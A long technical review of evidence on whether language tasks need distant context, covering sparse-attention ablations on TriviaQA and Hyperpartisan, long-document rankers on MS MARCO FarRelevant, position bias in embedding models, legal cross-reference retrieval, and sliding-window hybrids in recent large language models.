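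Perplexity did not reliably predict performance on the practical tasks. Nyström predicted masked words better than Linformer and Sinkhorn, but its F1 on TriviaQA was 8 points below Linformer's and 11 below Sinkhorn's.

Linformer, Nyström and Performer, the three designs without global tokens, had the lowest TriviaQA scores. In the other five designs, every question token was global, so every part of the article could attend to the question directly. In the three without global tokens, the article had access to the question only in compressed or approximate form. Some of the gap between them and the local models may therefore reflect this difference in access rather than the relative importance of local and distant text.

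### Two routes between distant passages

The model with overlapping blocks has two ways to move information across a document. One is the overlap itself. Take a token in block 10 of a text cut into blocks of 128. In the first layer it attends to all of block 10, the last 64 tokens of block 9 and the first 64 of block 11. In the second layer it attends to the same tokens, but those in block 11 have by then taken in the rest of their own block and the first 64 tokens of block 12. The token in block 10 now has indirect access to text 128 + 64 = 192 tokens beyond the end of its block. Each further layer adds another block, so after L layers the reach beyond a token's own block is

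64 + (L − 1) × 128

tokens on each side. With 24 layers this is 64 + 23 × 128 = 3,008 tokens, or about seven and a half pages. A token in the first block of a 4,096-token input can in principle draw on everything except the last 960 tokens.

To test the effect of the overlap, Xiong and colleagues removed it and doubled the block size to 256, so that each token still attended to 256 others. This split the input into 16 blocks with no attention between them.

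The model without window overlap kept its global tokens, so it could still connect any two passages in two layers. Removing overlap therefore tests only one of the model's two long-range mechanisms.

In theory, global tokens are enough on their own. Zaheer, Guruganesh and colleagues (2020) proved in *Big Bird* that a transformer can approximate any continuous function of its input sequence, to any accuracy, if its attention pattern includes one token linked to all the others. The proof does not need windows, but it shows only that suitable weights exist, not that training will find them or that a model of practical size could hold them. The paper also describes a task, finding the vector furthest from each vector in a list, that full attention solves in one layer. If an unproved conjecture in complexity theory holds, solving it with any attention pattern that has far fewer links takes a number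 of layers that grows almost in proportion to the length of the list.

### What happened without them

| Model | Perplexity | TriviaQA F1 | Hyperpartisan accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Overlap and global tokens | 3.39 | 72.9 | 95.0 |
| Global tokens only | 3.52 | 73.2 | 96.5 |
| Neither | 3.54 | 61.0 | 94.6 |

Removing the overlap made the model worse at predicting masked words but no worse at either task. Also removing the global tokens barely changed perplexity but lowered the TriviaQA score by 12 points. Perplexity alone would therefore have been a misleading guide to which mechanism to keep.

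Xiong and colleagues suspect that overlap improves perplexity mainly by helping tokens at the edges of blocks. This is plausible because in non-overlapping blocks of 256 tokens, half of all tokens have fewer than 64 neighbours on one side. With overlap, only tokens near the start and end of the text do. The best clues to a masked word are usually the nearest words on both sides, so tokens near a block edge are harder to predict for reasons unrelated to distant text. They also suggest that overlap may interfere with fine-tuning, because the model must extract local and distant information from the same few neighbours.

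The small differences in the table mean little. TriviaQA's development set has 7,993 questions, according to Zaheer and colleagues, so a score near 73 has a sampling error of about half a point. That is more than the 0.3 points separating the models with and without overlap. Each score is also the best from a search on that same development set over three learning rates, two warm-up settings and three random seeds, which is 18 runs per model if the team tried every combination. The result supports the claim that overlap did not noticeably help on TriviaQA, but not that it hurt. The 12-point drop is far too large to be explained by sampling error or the search.

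Hyperpartisan is an even weaker test, with only 645 articles in total. In *Revisiting Transformer-based Models for Long Document Classification*, Dai, Darkner and colleagues (2022) used a development set of 64 articles, so each article is worth 1.6 points. They advise against drawing practical conclusions from their Hyperpartisan results because the scores varied with the graphics card and the software version. On a set that small, the whole range in the table, from 94.6 to 96.5, would be little more than one article. Xiong and colleagues averaged over four random seeds, which reduces the variation between runs but not the uncertainty from having so few articles.

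The model with neither window overlap nor global tokens classified 94.6% of Hyperpartisan articles correctly, using only the vector of the first token, which could attend only to the first 256 tokens of the article. The Longformer paper had cited Hyperpartisan as a task that requires long context, partly because its smaller model scored 94.8 against 87.4 for RoBERTa. The models differ in size and the measures differ slightly, but a model limited to the opening of an article, fewer than 200 words, should not come this close if the classification depends on distant text. Performer also scored 94.9% despite almost failing at TriviaQA, so Hyperpartisan does not distinguish good long-range encoders from bad ones.

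The paper is inconsistent about how long its documents were, which affects how much its experiments show about long inputs. Its table gives average lengths of 769.8 tokens for TriviaQA, 3,333.9 for Hyperpartisan and 6,732.9 for the retrieval task, but according to the text, documents usually exceed 4,096 tokens in every task except Hyperpartisan. Beltagy and colleagues measured averages of 6,589 tokens for TriviaQA and 705 for Hyperpartisan. The 95th percentiles show the same mismatch, so the table's column headings are almost certainly in the wrong order, with the first figure belonging to Hyperpartisan and the last to TriviaQA. If TriviaQA articles averaged 770 tokens, about three blocks would cover one, and the ablation would show little about long inputs. With the headings corrected, a typical TriviaQA article fills the model's whole input, and the model never sees the part beyond 4,096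 tokens.

### Seeing the question or linking the passages

The drop on TriviaQA could come from the input layout rather than from a need for long-range links in the task itself. The question usually comes at the start of the input, so a model with neither overlap nor global tokens has it only in the first block and must mark possible answers in the other 15 blocks without access to it. For such a model, 61.0 is a surprisingly high score. The articles come with the question, so the main subject of the article is often a reasonable guess, and the answer may appear in the first block or in several places.

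Making the question's tokens global gives every block access to the question and lets blocks exchange evidence with each other. Only a benefit from that exchange would show that the task requires a model to combine distant passages. The ablation removes both effects, but other experiments separate them.

Beltagy and colleagues ran a RoBERTa baseline on separate segments, each with a copy of the question. Its layers cannot pass information between segments, yet on TriviaQA it came within a point of Longformer with global question tokens. This suggests that most of the 12-point drop came from hiding the question, and little from keeping the passages apart.

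Qin and colleagues ran something close to the opposite experiment. They also cut the TriviaQA input into separate segments of 512 tokens, but do not mention repeating the question, and RoBERTa scored only 63.45. The two studies used different training code, so repeating the question may not explain the whole 11-point difference. Their results for Longformer point the same way, though:

- in separate 512-token segments, 63.88;
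- with sliding windows over the whole input but no global tokens, 63.66;
- with the question's tokens made global as well, 72.96.

Longformer's continuous sliding windows did no better than segments that shared nothing. The global question tokens added nine points.

*Efficient Long-Text Understanding with Short-Text Models* (2022) introduces SLED, which encodes a long text in separate chunks, without global tokens, and puts the question in front of every chunk. A second network, the decoder, then reads all the encoded chunks and writes the answer. When the researchers encoded the question as a separate chunk instead, performance dropped significantly in every setting, even though the decoder could still read both the question and the text. Removing the question from the decoder's input made little difference as long as every chunk had been encoded with it. The encoder therefore needs the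 question while it reads each passage, because the question determines which details matter.

The table lists question-answering scores. The middle column gives the scores when each passage can attend to the question but not to other passages.

| Study and task | Question only at the start, no global tokens | Separate segments, question in each | Question visible throughout as global tokens |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
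| Xiong and colleagues, TriviaQA | 61.0 | Not tested | 73.2 |
| Qin and colleagues, TriviaQA | 63.7 | Not tested | 73.0 |
| Beltagy and colleagues, TriviaQA | Not tested | 74.3 | 75.2 |
| Beltagy and colleagues, WikiHop | 65.5 | 72.4 | 73.8 |

Beltagy and colleagues got the 65.5 in the WikiHop row by removing both global attention and the separate weights that Longformer uses for its global tokens, so it overstates the effect of global attention alone. When they removed only the weights, the model scored 72.2, so global attention itself accounted for 6.7 points.

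WikiHop is the most interesting case because its questions are meant to require a chain of facts from different articles. A model that encoded segments separately still scored only 1.4 points below Longformer after the same amount of fine-tuning, though longer fine-tuning widened the gap to 2.6. The designers may have overestimated how often the chain is necessary, or Longformer may be poor at following it, but these scores don't show which.

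Global tokens can also be tested on tasks with no question to share across the text. Dai and colleagues classified hospital discharge summaries by diagnosis and procedure, giving global attention to an increasing number of evenly spaced tokens. The added global tokens gave distant passages more ways to exchange information and made training more stable, but they did not improve F1.

### The missing row

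Xiong and colleagues list the memory use of a fourth model, with overlap but no global tokens, as 14.7 gigabytes, but they give no scores for it. Those scores would have shown whether overlap alone can carry information from the question to the rest of the article, a case in which distant information is certainly needed.

The results for Longformer partly fill the gap. The tested version has 12 layers, and each token attends to 256 others on each side, so information can travel 12 × 256 = 3,072 tokens. Information from a question at the start can therefore reach most of a 4,096-token input. Yet without global tokens the model scored 63.66 on TriviaQA and 65.5 on WikiHop, well below models that read short segments with the question attached. The information did not arrive in a useful form. This supports the second of the two explanations that Xiong and colleagues considered, that overlap carries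 information poorly over a distance. It also weakens the inference from their main result, because if overlap hardly works even for the question, removing it without loss does not show whether the rest of the task has long-range dependencies.

The ablation in Zaheer and colleagues' work shows that windows alone can fail on much shorter inputs. They tested the parts of BigBird on texts of 512 tokens, which full attention can handle easily. On SQuAD, where the answer to a question lies in a short passage, the figures were:

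| Attention | Masked words recovered | SQuAD | MNLI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Full attention (BERT) | 64.2 | 88.5 | 83.4 |
| Random links only | 60.1 | 83.0 | 80.2 |
| Window only | 58.3 | 76.4 | 73.1 |
| Random links and window | 62.7 | 85.1 | 80.5 |

In MNLI, the model judges whether one sentence follows from another. Both tasks require comparing two pieces of text, and windows did worse than random links on both. Zaheer and colleagues concluded that windows and random links together were still insufficient and added global tokens, but the table has no row that isolates the effect of global tokens.

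A later comparison in the same paper suggests that the global tokens made the random links unnecessary. For question answering, one version of BigBird used 128 global tokens plus random links, and another used between 230 and 430 global tokens, depending on the task, and no random links. The two scored 79.5 and 78.7 on TriviaQA and tied at 75.9 on WikiHop, while the second version was three points better at finding the right paragraph in Natural Questions. The versions also encode positions differently, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the random links. *An Exploration of Hierarchical Attention Transformers for Efficient Long Document Classification* (2022) notes that BigBird takes more computation to run than Longformer, with borderline gains on some benchmarks and none on others.

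### Larger blocks

To find out whether the tasks reward more context at all, Xiong and colleagues varied the block size in the model without overlap, keeping the global tokens:

| Block size | Blocks in a 4,096-token input | TriviaQA F1 | Perplexity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 64 | 64 | 68.9 | 4.16 |
| 128 | 32 | 70.7 | 3.74 |
| 256 | 16 | 73.2 | 3.52 |
| 512 | 8 | 73.5 | 3.39 |

They take the steady improvement as a sign that longer context generally helps and that overlap is an ineffective way to provide it. The same results could also support the view that the task is local, since blocks of 64 tokens, or about 50 words, already reach 68.9, and the gain almost disappears beyond 256 tokens.

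Scores would rise with block size even on a perfectly local task, because larger blocks also leave fewer tokens at boundaries. Suppose the evidence for each answer is a single sentence of 30 tokens. A boundary would cut through that sentence about 45% of the time with blocks of 64 tokens, 23% with 128, 11% with 256 and 6% with 512. If this were the only effect, the gain would roughly halve with each doubling of block size. The measured gains were 1.8, 2.5 and 0.3 points, so cut sentences are probably not the whole explanation. Overlap softens the effect of boundaries, yet the model with overlap scored 72.9, no better than sealed blocks of 256, which is further evidence against that explanation.

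Each model in the sweep was also pretrained separately with its own block size. Larger blocks produced encoders that predicted words better, which may have improved question answering regardless of how much context the questions needed. But the model with overlap is a counterexample here too, since it had the same perplexity as the model with blocks of 512 and answered questions no better than the one with blocks of 256.

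The TriviaQA scores most closely track the number of tokens that each token can attend to directly. The models with 256 visible tokens scored about 73 with or without overlap, the model with 128 scored lower, and the model with 512 did hardly better. A paragraph or so of direct context seems to be enough for this encoder on this task. This gives some support to the view that the task is local, but the sweep includes no model with full attention, so it can't show how much a working way to combine passages several pages apart would help.

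When Xiong and colleagues started from RoBERTa's weights instead of training from scratch, the model with sealed blocks reached an F1 of 77.9, against 77.8 for Longformer trained the same way. The sealed-block model makes about half as many comparisons and processed 14,800 words a second in pretraining, against Longformer's 6,600. This is the paper's strongest practical result, because a developer could save half the compute with no visible loss in accuracy. The gain of more than four points from better initial weights matters more for the dispute over locality, since it is at least nearly as large as the whole difference between blocks of 64 and 512 tokens. BigBird's higher scores on TriviaQA are also hard to credit to its attention pattern. Beltagy and colleagues point out that its pretraining used 16 times as much compute as Longformer's.

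Document classification depends even less on window size. On the discharge summaries, which average more than 2,000 tokens, Dai and colleagues shrank Longformer's window from 512 tokens to 32. F1 fell from 68.5 to 67.9, with a spread of about 0.3 between runs, and training was almost three times as fast. The diagnosis is often in a short phrase, and the single global token can collect such phrases from the whole text. *From Global to Local* (2026) reports a modest but statistically significant effect of window size in a recent classifier. The effect was inconsistent, with windows of 10 and 50 doing equally well and a window of 30 doing worse.

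Overlap helps some classifiers. Dai and colleagues also tested hierarchical models, which encode short segments separately and then combine one vector per segment in two further layers. Performance improved when each segment began with the last quarter of the one before. This overlap repeats some text so that a phrase cut at a segment boundary appears whole in the next segment. It restores local context but does not extend the reach of attention layer by layer. Qin and colleagues tried a similar overlap on coreference, covering half of each segment, and saw no gain.

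### Distant text within reach

Most of these experiments don't show whether a model fails to use distant text or doesn't need it. Coreference makes this easier to determine, because the distance between two mentions of the same person is known. Qin and colleagues tested Longformer on OntoNotes, a collection of texts with every mention labelled, first in separate segments and then with attention across the whole text. In one of their two coreference systems, the score rose from 75.74 with 128-token segments to 77.36 with 512-token segments, then fell to 76.32 with no segmentation. The other system levelled off at about 77.6.

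Qin and colleagues then scored pairs of mentions separately by distance, from a few tokens apart to more than 512. Every model did best on pairs 16 to 32 tokens apart and worse on distant ones. On the distant pairs, Longformer did worse than the same model with shorter context, and the difference was statistically significant. Any advantage from capturing distant links should have appeared there, so they conclude that the long-range attention fails to capture long-distance information.

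This is good evidence that the mechanism is weak, with two reservations. First, OntoNotes texts average only 467 tokens, so the most distant pairs come from a minority of documents. Second, Beltagy and colleagues observed that mentions in OntoNotes are usually close together, so a system can join them into chains without its encoder linking the segments. For example, if a character is named in every paragraph, the system can connect the first mention to the last through the mentions in between.

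Qin and colleagues also measured how strongly each token influenced the predictions of XLNet, which carries a memory from one segment to the next. They used 128 documents of just over 1,000 tokens from DocNLI, where the model must decide whether a document supports a statement. With segments of 128 tokens, the last segment accounted for 53.4% of the total influence and the first for less than 0.01%. XLNet was evidently making almost no use of the beginning. It is less clear whether it should have, since nobody marked where the evidence was. RoBERTa had the best score on that task, an F1 of 48.96, reading only 128 tokens of each input, while Longformer got 44.42 with the full text. All the models scored too low for this to show that 128 tokens are enough. It may only show that none of them could do the task.

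The approximate designs have a separate problem, which is that scores can drop sharply when many layers use them. Qin and colleagues took an encoder that scored about 78 on coreference and replaced its attention layers with Performer's approximation, one at a time from the top. The first few replacements did little harm, but with all 12 layers replaced the score was around 20. This probably helps explain why a 24-layer Performer did so badly on TriviaQA in the Meta experiment. That result doesn't show whether TriviaQA needs distant text.

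Summarisation did benefit from longer attention. Qin and colleagues used a version of Longformer whose decoder always attends to the whole document, and varied only how they divided the document for the encoder. On government reports averaging 7,900 tokens, the share of words matching a human summary rose from 53.86 with pieces of 512 tokens to 54.83 with 1,536 and 56.60 with no division. For television scripts the gain was under a point. Even with no division, the encoder's windows covered only about 1,000 tokens, so the improvement may come from encoding each passage with its immediate context rather than from linking distant parts of the report. But the gains did continue well past the 256 tokens at which TriviaQA scores had nearly levelled off.

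## Document retrieval from the first block

In the third task of their ablation, Xiong and colleagues had each encoder find the Wikipedia article that contains the answer to a question. They scored the encoders by mean reciprocal rank, in which a question earns one point if the encoder ranks the right article first, half a point if second, a third of a point if third, and so on, averaged over all questions. Out of 100, the model with window overlap and global tokens scored 85.0, the model without overlap 86.3, and the model with neither 85.4.

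As on Hyperpartisan, the model with neither could use only the first 256 tokens of an article, about two thirds of a page, though the articles probably average more than 3,000 tokens. It still did at least as well as all eight designs that could read 4,096 tokens, whose scores ranged from 66.8 for Performer to 85.0 for overlapping blocks.

Xiong and colleagues take this as a hint that the task is highly local and has a strong position bias, but they warn that the gap may be too small to be conclusive. They used only one global token for this task and suspect that adding more, for example at passage boundaries, would help. The scores also call for caution because each is the best of up to six runs on the same questions. In addition, the models ranked only the articles collected for those questions, not all of Wikipedia, and a rough idea of an article's subject helps a lot in a small pool.

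The opening of an article names its subject, which may be enough to identify the article even when the answer is on page 6, though the researchers do not discuss this possibility. Jalocha and Michelsen (2026), in *CRAwLeR*, cite an analysis of Google queries in which the passage that users wanted came, on average, 7.6 passages into the document. The questions in Xiong and colleagues' task also come from Google searches. A few very deep passages could have raised that average, so most answers may still be near the top, but the figure is hard to reconcile with the idea that the first 256 tokens usually contain the answer.

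A model that reads only the first block of a document can outperform one that reads more, either because a single early passage is enough to judge relevance or because the opening indicates the document's subject. Labels that mark only the relevant document can't distinguish these cases. Telling them apart requires a collection that also records where the relevant passage lies in each document.

### Twenty rankers against the first 512 tokens

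MS MARCO, a collection of questions from Microsoft's Bing search log, comes close to providing this. Its makers had people judge passages, then transferred those judgements to the web pages the passages came from. Boytsov and colleagues first posted a study of the collection in 2022 and have revised it several times. The December 2025 version covers more than 20 rankers, and an earlier version, under a different title, gives the scores of individual models.

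A search engine first retrieves candidate documents for each query (100 for MS MARCO), and the ranker reorders them. Nearly all the rankers here are cross-encoders, which read the query and the document together, whereas Xiong and colleagues' encoder turned each document into a vector without seeing the query. Boytsov and colleagues cut documents to 1,431 tokens (about three and a half pages), trained each ranker with three random seeds, and compared it with its own FirstP baseline.

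The long-document rankers work in two ways. Some read the whole text at once, either with sparse attention, as Longformer and BigBird do, or with full attention. Others split the text into chunks, read the query with each chunk separately, and combine the results. The simplest of these, MaxP, scores every chunk and keeps the best:

score(q, d) = max over i of F(q, chunk_i)

where F is the ranker's score for the query q and one chunk of the document d. PARADE, a more elaborate family, combines the vectors of the chunks before scoring. One of its variants does this with a small additional transformer, through which chunks can exchange information.

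No ranker beat its FirstP baseline by more than 5% on average across MS MARCO, the queries of the TREC Deep Learning track (which have many more relevance judgements each) and Robust04, a set of news and government documents. The best was PARADE with a simple weighted average of chunks, which took 2.5 times as long to run. Longformer gained 3.6%, and BigBird lost 7.3%. Choosing a better short encoder helped about as much as reading the rest of the document. On the MS MARCO development queries, FirstP with the encoder ELECTRA had a mean reciprocal rank of 0.417, compared with 0.416 for PARADE with the older BERT.

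To test whether 1,431 tokens were too few for a long-document ranker to show a benefit, Boytsov and colleagues gave PARADE between one and six chunks. Its average gain over a single chunk was 3.2% with two chunks, 3.7% with three, 4.3% with four and 4.0% with six, so the extra text soon stopped helping.

Boytsov and colleagues then looked for the relevant passages in the MS MARCO documents. Microsoft had collected the passages and the pages at different times, so the texts often differed slightly. Earlier researchers had found exact matches for only 32% of the passages, but approximate matching located about 85%. Of these, an estimated 85.9% start in the first chunk of 477 tokens and another 9.1% in the second. The unmatched passages could bias the estimate, but the first-chunk figure is similar, 83.8%, in a separate data set where crowd workers marked the relevant text by hand. The average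 MS MARCO document has about 1,400 tokens, or three chunks. Some documents fit in one chunk, which raises the share, but if the passages were spread evenly, far fewer than 86% would start there.

This is strong evidence of position bias, but it doesn't fully explain the tie. If FirstP failed on every query whose passage starts after the first chunk, and a long ranker did as well on those queries as on the rest, the long ranker would lead by 1/0.859 − 1, or about 16%. The largest lead on the MS MARCO development queries was 6.3%. Either the openings of documents with later passages contain enough about their subject for FirstP to rank many of them well, or the long rankers make poor use of later passages.

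### Moving the relevant passage

Boytsov and colleagues built MS MARCO FarRelevant from MS MARCO passages to test the rankers on documents whose opening contains no relevant passage. For each query, they joined randomly chosen irrelevant passages until the text exceeded 512 tokens, then added a shuffled mix of the one relevant passage and more irrelevant ones, keeping the whole document within 1,431 tokens. They tested the rankers on 1,000 queries, first as trained on ordinary MS MARCO ("zero-shot") and then after fine-tuning on 50,000 FarRelevant queries.

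The scores below are mean reciprocal ranks on a scale from 0 to 1. Shuffling the 100 candidates at random gives 0.052, and keeping the search engine's order gives 0.207.

| Ranker | Average gain over FirstP, standard collections | FarRelevant, zero-shot | FarRelevant, fine-tuned |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FirstP | – | 0.016 | 0.090 |
| MaxP | +1.9% | 0.297 | 0.328 |
| Average of chunk vectors (AvgP) | +0.4% | 0.154 | 0.365 |
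| PARADE, weighted average | +5.0% | 0.300 | 0.337 |
| PARADE, small transformer | +4.2% | 0.243 | 0.419 |
| Longformer | +3.6% | 0.233 | 0.399 |
| MOSAIC (full attention) | +2.4% | 0.120 | 0.397 |

FirstP was bound to fail on FarRelevant, where the start of each document is unrelated to the query. Before fine-tuning, it did worse than random order, probably because it promoted documents whose first passages happened to resemble the query, and these are never the relevant ones. Its failure confirms that the collection works as designed but is weak evidence about real web pages, which tend to open with a title and an introduction.

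The long rankers are more informative. Of the five that read the whole text at once, only Longformer improved on the search engine's order zero-shot. The other four scored between 0.069 and 0.126, which is worse than the search engine. These rankers had been trained on the later text of MS MARCO documents too, but most of the relevant passages were at the top, and the rankers had evidently learned to favor that position. Boytsov and colleagues also report chance-level results for RankGPT, which prompts large, general-purpose commercial language models to order the documents. They suggest that the failing models have overfitted to position bias. This explanation is less convincing for RankGPT, which does not train its models on MS MARCO's labels, so the cause there may be different.

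After fine-tuning, most of the long rankers that had done badly beat MaxP by 13 to 28%. Their attention could evidently already connect tokens up to 1,431 positions apart, and they had lacked only the training examples. A tie with FirstP on the standard collections was therefore a poor measure of their ability, although 1,431 tokens is a short distance by current standards.

### What MaxP's score means

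MaxP, trained on the same biased data, lost less than the rankers that read the whole text at once. Its mean reciprocal rank fell by about a quarter, from 0.392 on the MS MARCO development queries to 0.297 zero-shot on FarRelevant, while Longformer's fell by more than 40%, from 0.412 to 0.233. MaxP reads every chunk in the same way, wherever it appears on the page, so it can't learn that the top matters more. It also can't combine two chunks, because it keeps only the highest score. Even with these limits, its zero-shot score on FarRelevant was more than five times that of a random order. The relevance of a document must therefore usually be visible in one chunk, read alone with the query, so the task is still local even without the position bias.

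The fine-tuned long rankers beat MaxP by as much as 28%, and in this collection that lead must come from better ways of picking out one passage among many. It can't come from combining evidence spread over several passages, because every passage except one is a random distractor. MaxP is vulnerable here because each additional chunk is another chance for an irrelevant passage to get a high score by accident.

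Some of the lead over MaxP may come from a new position bias. In FarRelevant, the relevant passage never starts in the first 512 tokens, so a model that tracks position, such as Longformer, can learn to ignore the opening. Position bias can't explain the whole lead, because AvgP, which averages the chunk vectors regardless of order, also beat MaxP by 11% after fine-tuning.

Boytsov and colleagues acknowledge that documents made of random passages are an imperfect substitute for real ones. The substitution favours MaxP in particular. In a real document, a passage may contain only "the fee is due in March", while a heading two pages earlier gives the fee's purpose. FarRelevant includes no such cases because MS MARCO's passages were short answers that people had judged in isolation.

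### Embedding models and long documents

Large search systems usually can't run a cross-encoder on every document. Instead, they use embedding models, also called dense retrievers, to turn each document into a single vector in advance, then compare that vector with the query's. Xiong and colleagues' encoder worked this way. When embedding models began to accept longer inputs, researchers built benchmarks to test them, and the first results looked much like those for rankers.

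LoCo, a benchmark from 2024, has twelve data sets, and in eleven of them the documents average tens of thousands of tokens. Boytsov and colleagues note that E5, an embedding model that reads at most 512 tokens, still scores between 0.4 and 0.85 on seven of the twelve. That limit is less than 3% of a 20,000-token document. The scores are NDCG@10, which runs from 0 to 1 and rewards placing relevant documents near the top of the first ten results. A model that reads more text has little room to improve on 0.85 but plenty to improve on 0.4, so the evidence for locality varies across the data sets.

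E5's success led other researchers to propose a harder benchmark, LongEmbed, which mixes real documents with artificial ones. A version of E5 extended to 4,096 tokens did well on LongEmbed but scored no better than chance on FarRelevant. It had not been fine-tuned on FarRelevant, so that score may reflect its earlier training. On the MS MARCO development queries, its mean reciprocal rank was 7% lower with the longer text than with only the first 512 tokens.

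An embedding model that accepts a long text does not necessarily represent all of it. In *Collapse of Dense Retrievers* (2025), Fayyaz, Modarressi and colleagues isolated this effect using Wikipedia texts in which a single sentence answers a question, such as which country the engineer Wonyong Sung is a citizen of. They removed every other sentence that mentioned the subject. They then put the answering sentence first, second, third and so on, leaving the rest of the text unchanged, and recorded the retriever's similarity score for the question and the text.

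In all the retrievers tested, the similarity fell across 250 questions when the sentence moved away from the start. The researchers report the difference as a t-statistic, which is the average change divided by its standard error. It shows that the fall is consistent, but not how many places a document would drop in a ranking. The researchers also found similar preferences for short documents, repeated names and exact wording. When they combined several of these features in a decoy without the answer, the retrievers chose the document with the answer less than 10% of the time.

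Even when an embedding model reads a whole document, its vector can mostly reflect the beginning. Schuhmacher, Michail and colleagues (2026) rearranged the segments of documents and found that the vectors represent early segments much more strongly than later ones (*Information Representation Fairness in Long-Document Embeddings*). So if a model that reads only the start of each document performs as well as one that reads all of it, that is weak evidence that the rest of the document does not matter.

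### A preference learned from data

Coelho, Martins and colleagues, in *Dwell in the Beginning*, traced a retriever's preference for the start of a document through the stages of its training. The preference arose when the model learned, without labels, to match pieces of text from the same document, and fine-tuning on MS MARCO strengthened it. This fits Boytsov and colleagues' account of the rankers, but neither study controlled where the relevant text appeared in an embedding model's training data.

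In *Is Position Bias in Dense Retrievers Built In—or Learned from Data?*, Yu, Han and Park (2026) divided Wikipedia articles into thirds and had a language model write a question about each third. To make sure that only the intended third answered a question, they had three rerankers score the question against each third, and kept it only if all three rerankers scored the intended third higher than the others by a set margin. They then fine-tuned eight models with different architectures separately on each of four training sets of about 41,000 questions. One set had questions only about the beginnings of articles, one only about the middles, one only about the ends, and one had an equal mix.

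In all eight models, those trained on beginnings did best when the answer came early, and those trained on ends did best when it came late. This happened even though, before this training, the encoders had slightly favoured the start of a text and the text generators had slightly favoured the end. The table gives the position sensitivity of four models on a set of short passages. Position sensitivity is 1 minus the ratio of the score at the worst answer position to the score at the best, so 0 means that position makes no difference.

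| Model | Trained on beginnings | Trained on middles | Trained on ends | Trained on an equal mix |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BERT | 0.281 | 0.371 | 0.533 | 0.136 |
| Longformer | 0.304 | 0.236 | 0.331 | 0.143 |
| ModernBERT-large | 0.348 | 0.166 | 0.335 | 0.082 |
| TinyLlama without position encoding | 0.561 | 0.271 | 0.389 | 0.132 |

Training on the equal mix did not reduce accuracy. ModernBERT-large had an average NDCG@10 of 0.557 with it, against 0.490 when trained on beginnings alone. Yu and colleagues report that balanced training reduced sensitivity by 56 to 87% across all their tests.

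Boytsov and colleagues, by contrast, had only limited success when they tried to remove the bias from their training data. The two efforts differ in the kind of model, the length of the documents and the source of the questions, so it is hard to say which difference matters. Yu and colleagues had an easier job in one respect, because they wrote their own questions and could control where the relevant passage appeared. Anyone correcting an existing collection has to work with the few late passages it contains.

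Their experiment concerns only position bias. Every question is local by construction, because the filter discarded any question that a single third of the article did not clearly answer. The team had asked for questions about all three thirds of each article, but 70% of the questions that survived the filter were about the first. Position can't have misled the rerankers directly, since they scored each third on its own. A likelier reason is that the beginning of an article names its subject in full and later parts refer back to it, so a later passage often looks like a poor answer when read alone. If so, the filter removed many of the cases in which a passage needs distant text to make sense.

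### Passages that need another passage

Jalocha and Michelsen set out to collect such cases in the retrieval of passages, or chunks, from long documents. Most systems encode each chunk separately, so a chunk loses whatever meaning it drew from the surrounding text. In the law, the missing text is easy to identify because one provision cites another by number.

Their example concerns police training. The question is whose costs must be reimbursed if an officer fails to complete the training through their own fault. The target chunk says that the police's costs are reimbursable in the cases covered by paragraph 4(1), but doesn't mention fault. Paragraph 4(1) mentions the officer's fault but not who gets the money. A retriever that encodes the target chunk alone lacks the information to connect it with the question. Unlike in FarRelevant, reading every chunk separately and keeping the best score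 would not be enough.

Jalocha and Michelsen used software to detect the references in Danish and Polish legislation, and had a language model write questions that depend on them. They discarded the questions that a retriever could already answer from isolated chunks. They point out that this last step is missing from three earlier benchmarks of the same ability, DAPR, ConTEB and SitEmb, which mostly reuse questions written for other purposes. ConTEB does check that a chunk is insufficient by itself, but a chunk can also be insufficient because the question is vague or the answer is missing, so this check doesn't establish that the surrounding document would help.

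The documents are at least 32,000 tokens long, too long for any embedding model the researchers knew of to read whole. As a strong baseline, they used a method from Anthropic in which a language model reads the full document and writes a short note for each chunk, typically 50 to 100 tokens, that places it in context. The retriever then encodes the note together with the chunk. According to Jalocha and Michelsen, Anthropic had reported that such notes cut failed retrievals by 35% on its own mix of code, fiction and scientific papers. This suggests that chunks need outside context in fields well beyond law.

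On the legal questions, the best system put the target chunk among its first ten results 55% of the time in Danish and 59% in Polish. Jalocha and Michelsen attribute most of the remaining failures to the language model that wrote the notes, not to the retriever. Even when the target was in the top ten, the cited provision often ranked above it. This is understandable, since in the police example the question shares its wording with paragraph 4(1), not with the target. Some failures must also come from the questions, since in a manual check of a random sample, only about 80% aimed at the intended chunk and required its context.

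These collections are the clearest retrieval test so far in which a short passage is not enough, but they are small, with seven documents in each language. The cited provision may also be close by. Paragraph 4(1), for example, could be a few lines above the paragraph that cites it, and a somewhat larger chunk would then include both. Because Jalocha and Michelsen wrote their questions for passages with cross-references, the results don't show how often a lawyer's ordinary search would depend on one.

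## Sliding-window attention in current large language models

To limit how much the computation for each new token grows with the context, many developers of large language models now use a sliding window in most layers and full attention in a few. These hybrids score about as well on the most widely quoted benchmarks as models with full attention throughout. Either a few full-attention layers give a model all the access to distant text that it needs, or the benchmarks have too few tasks that depend on distant text to show a difference.

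### Many windowed layers, a few full ones

Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4 31B*, the description published with a 31-billion-parameter model, gives a window of 1,024 tokens. Raschka, in *Gemma 4 Architecture and Benchmark Notes*, counts 50 sliding-window layers and 10 full-attention layers, arranged in repeating groups of five and one. Other developers have chosen different sizes:

| Model | Window in tokens | Window in pages | Windowed layers per full-attention layer |
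| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 2,048 | 5 | 3 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 1,024 | 2.5 | 5 |
| Step 3.7 Flash | 512 | 1.3 | 3 |
| ZGCM-1 | 128 | 0.3 | 5 |

The other figures come from *Muse Glimmer 30B* (2026), vLLM's *Step 3.7 Flash* and *ZGCM-1* (2026). All but the first of these models accept about 256,000 tokens, or 640 pages.

Sliding-window attention mainly saves memory, because a windowed layer keeps keys and values only for the tokens inside its window. For a 20,000-token report, Gemma 4's 50 windowed layers hold 1,024 positions each and its 10 full-attention layers hold 20,000 each, for a total of about 251,000, compared with 1.2 million if all 60 layers used full attention. The saving matters most for agents, which reread a growing record at every step, and *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) gives the latency and cost of such work as the reason for its hybrid design.

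In each full-attention layer of a hybrid, a token on page 45 can attend directly to every token on page 3, a much wider channel than the few global tokens of the 2021 encoders. The first such layer in *ZGCM-1* is the sixth. The five layers before it let a token draw on at most 5 × 127 = 635 earlier tokens, and from the sixth layer on it can draw on all earlier tokens. So if a hybrid matches a model with full attention throughout, the result suggests that a few full-attention layers are enough to fetch distant text, not that the tasks are local.

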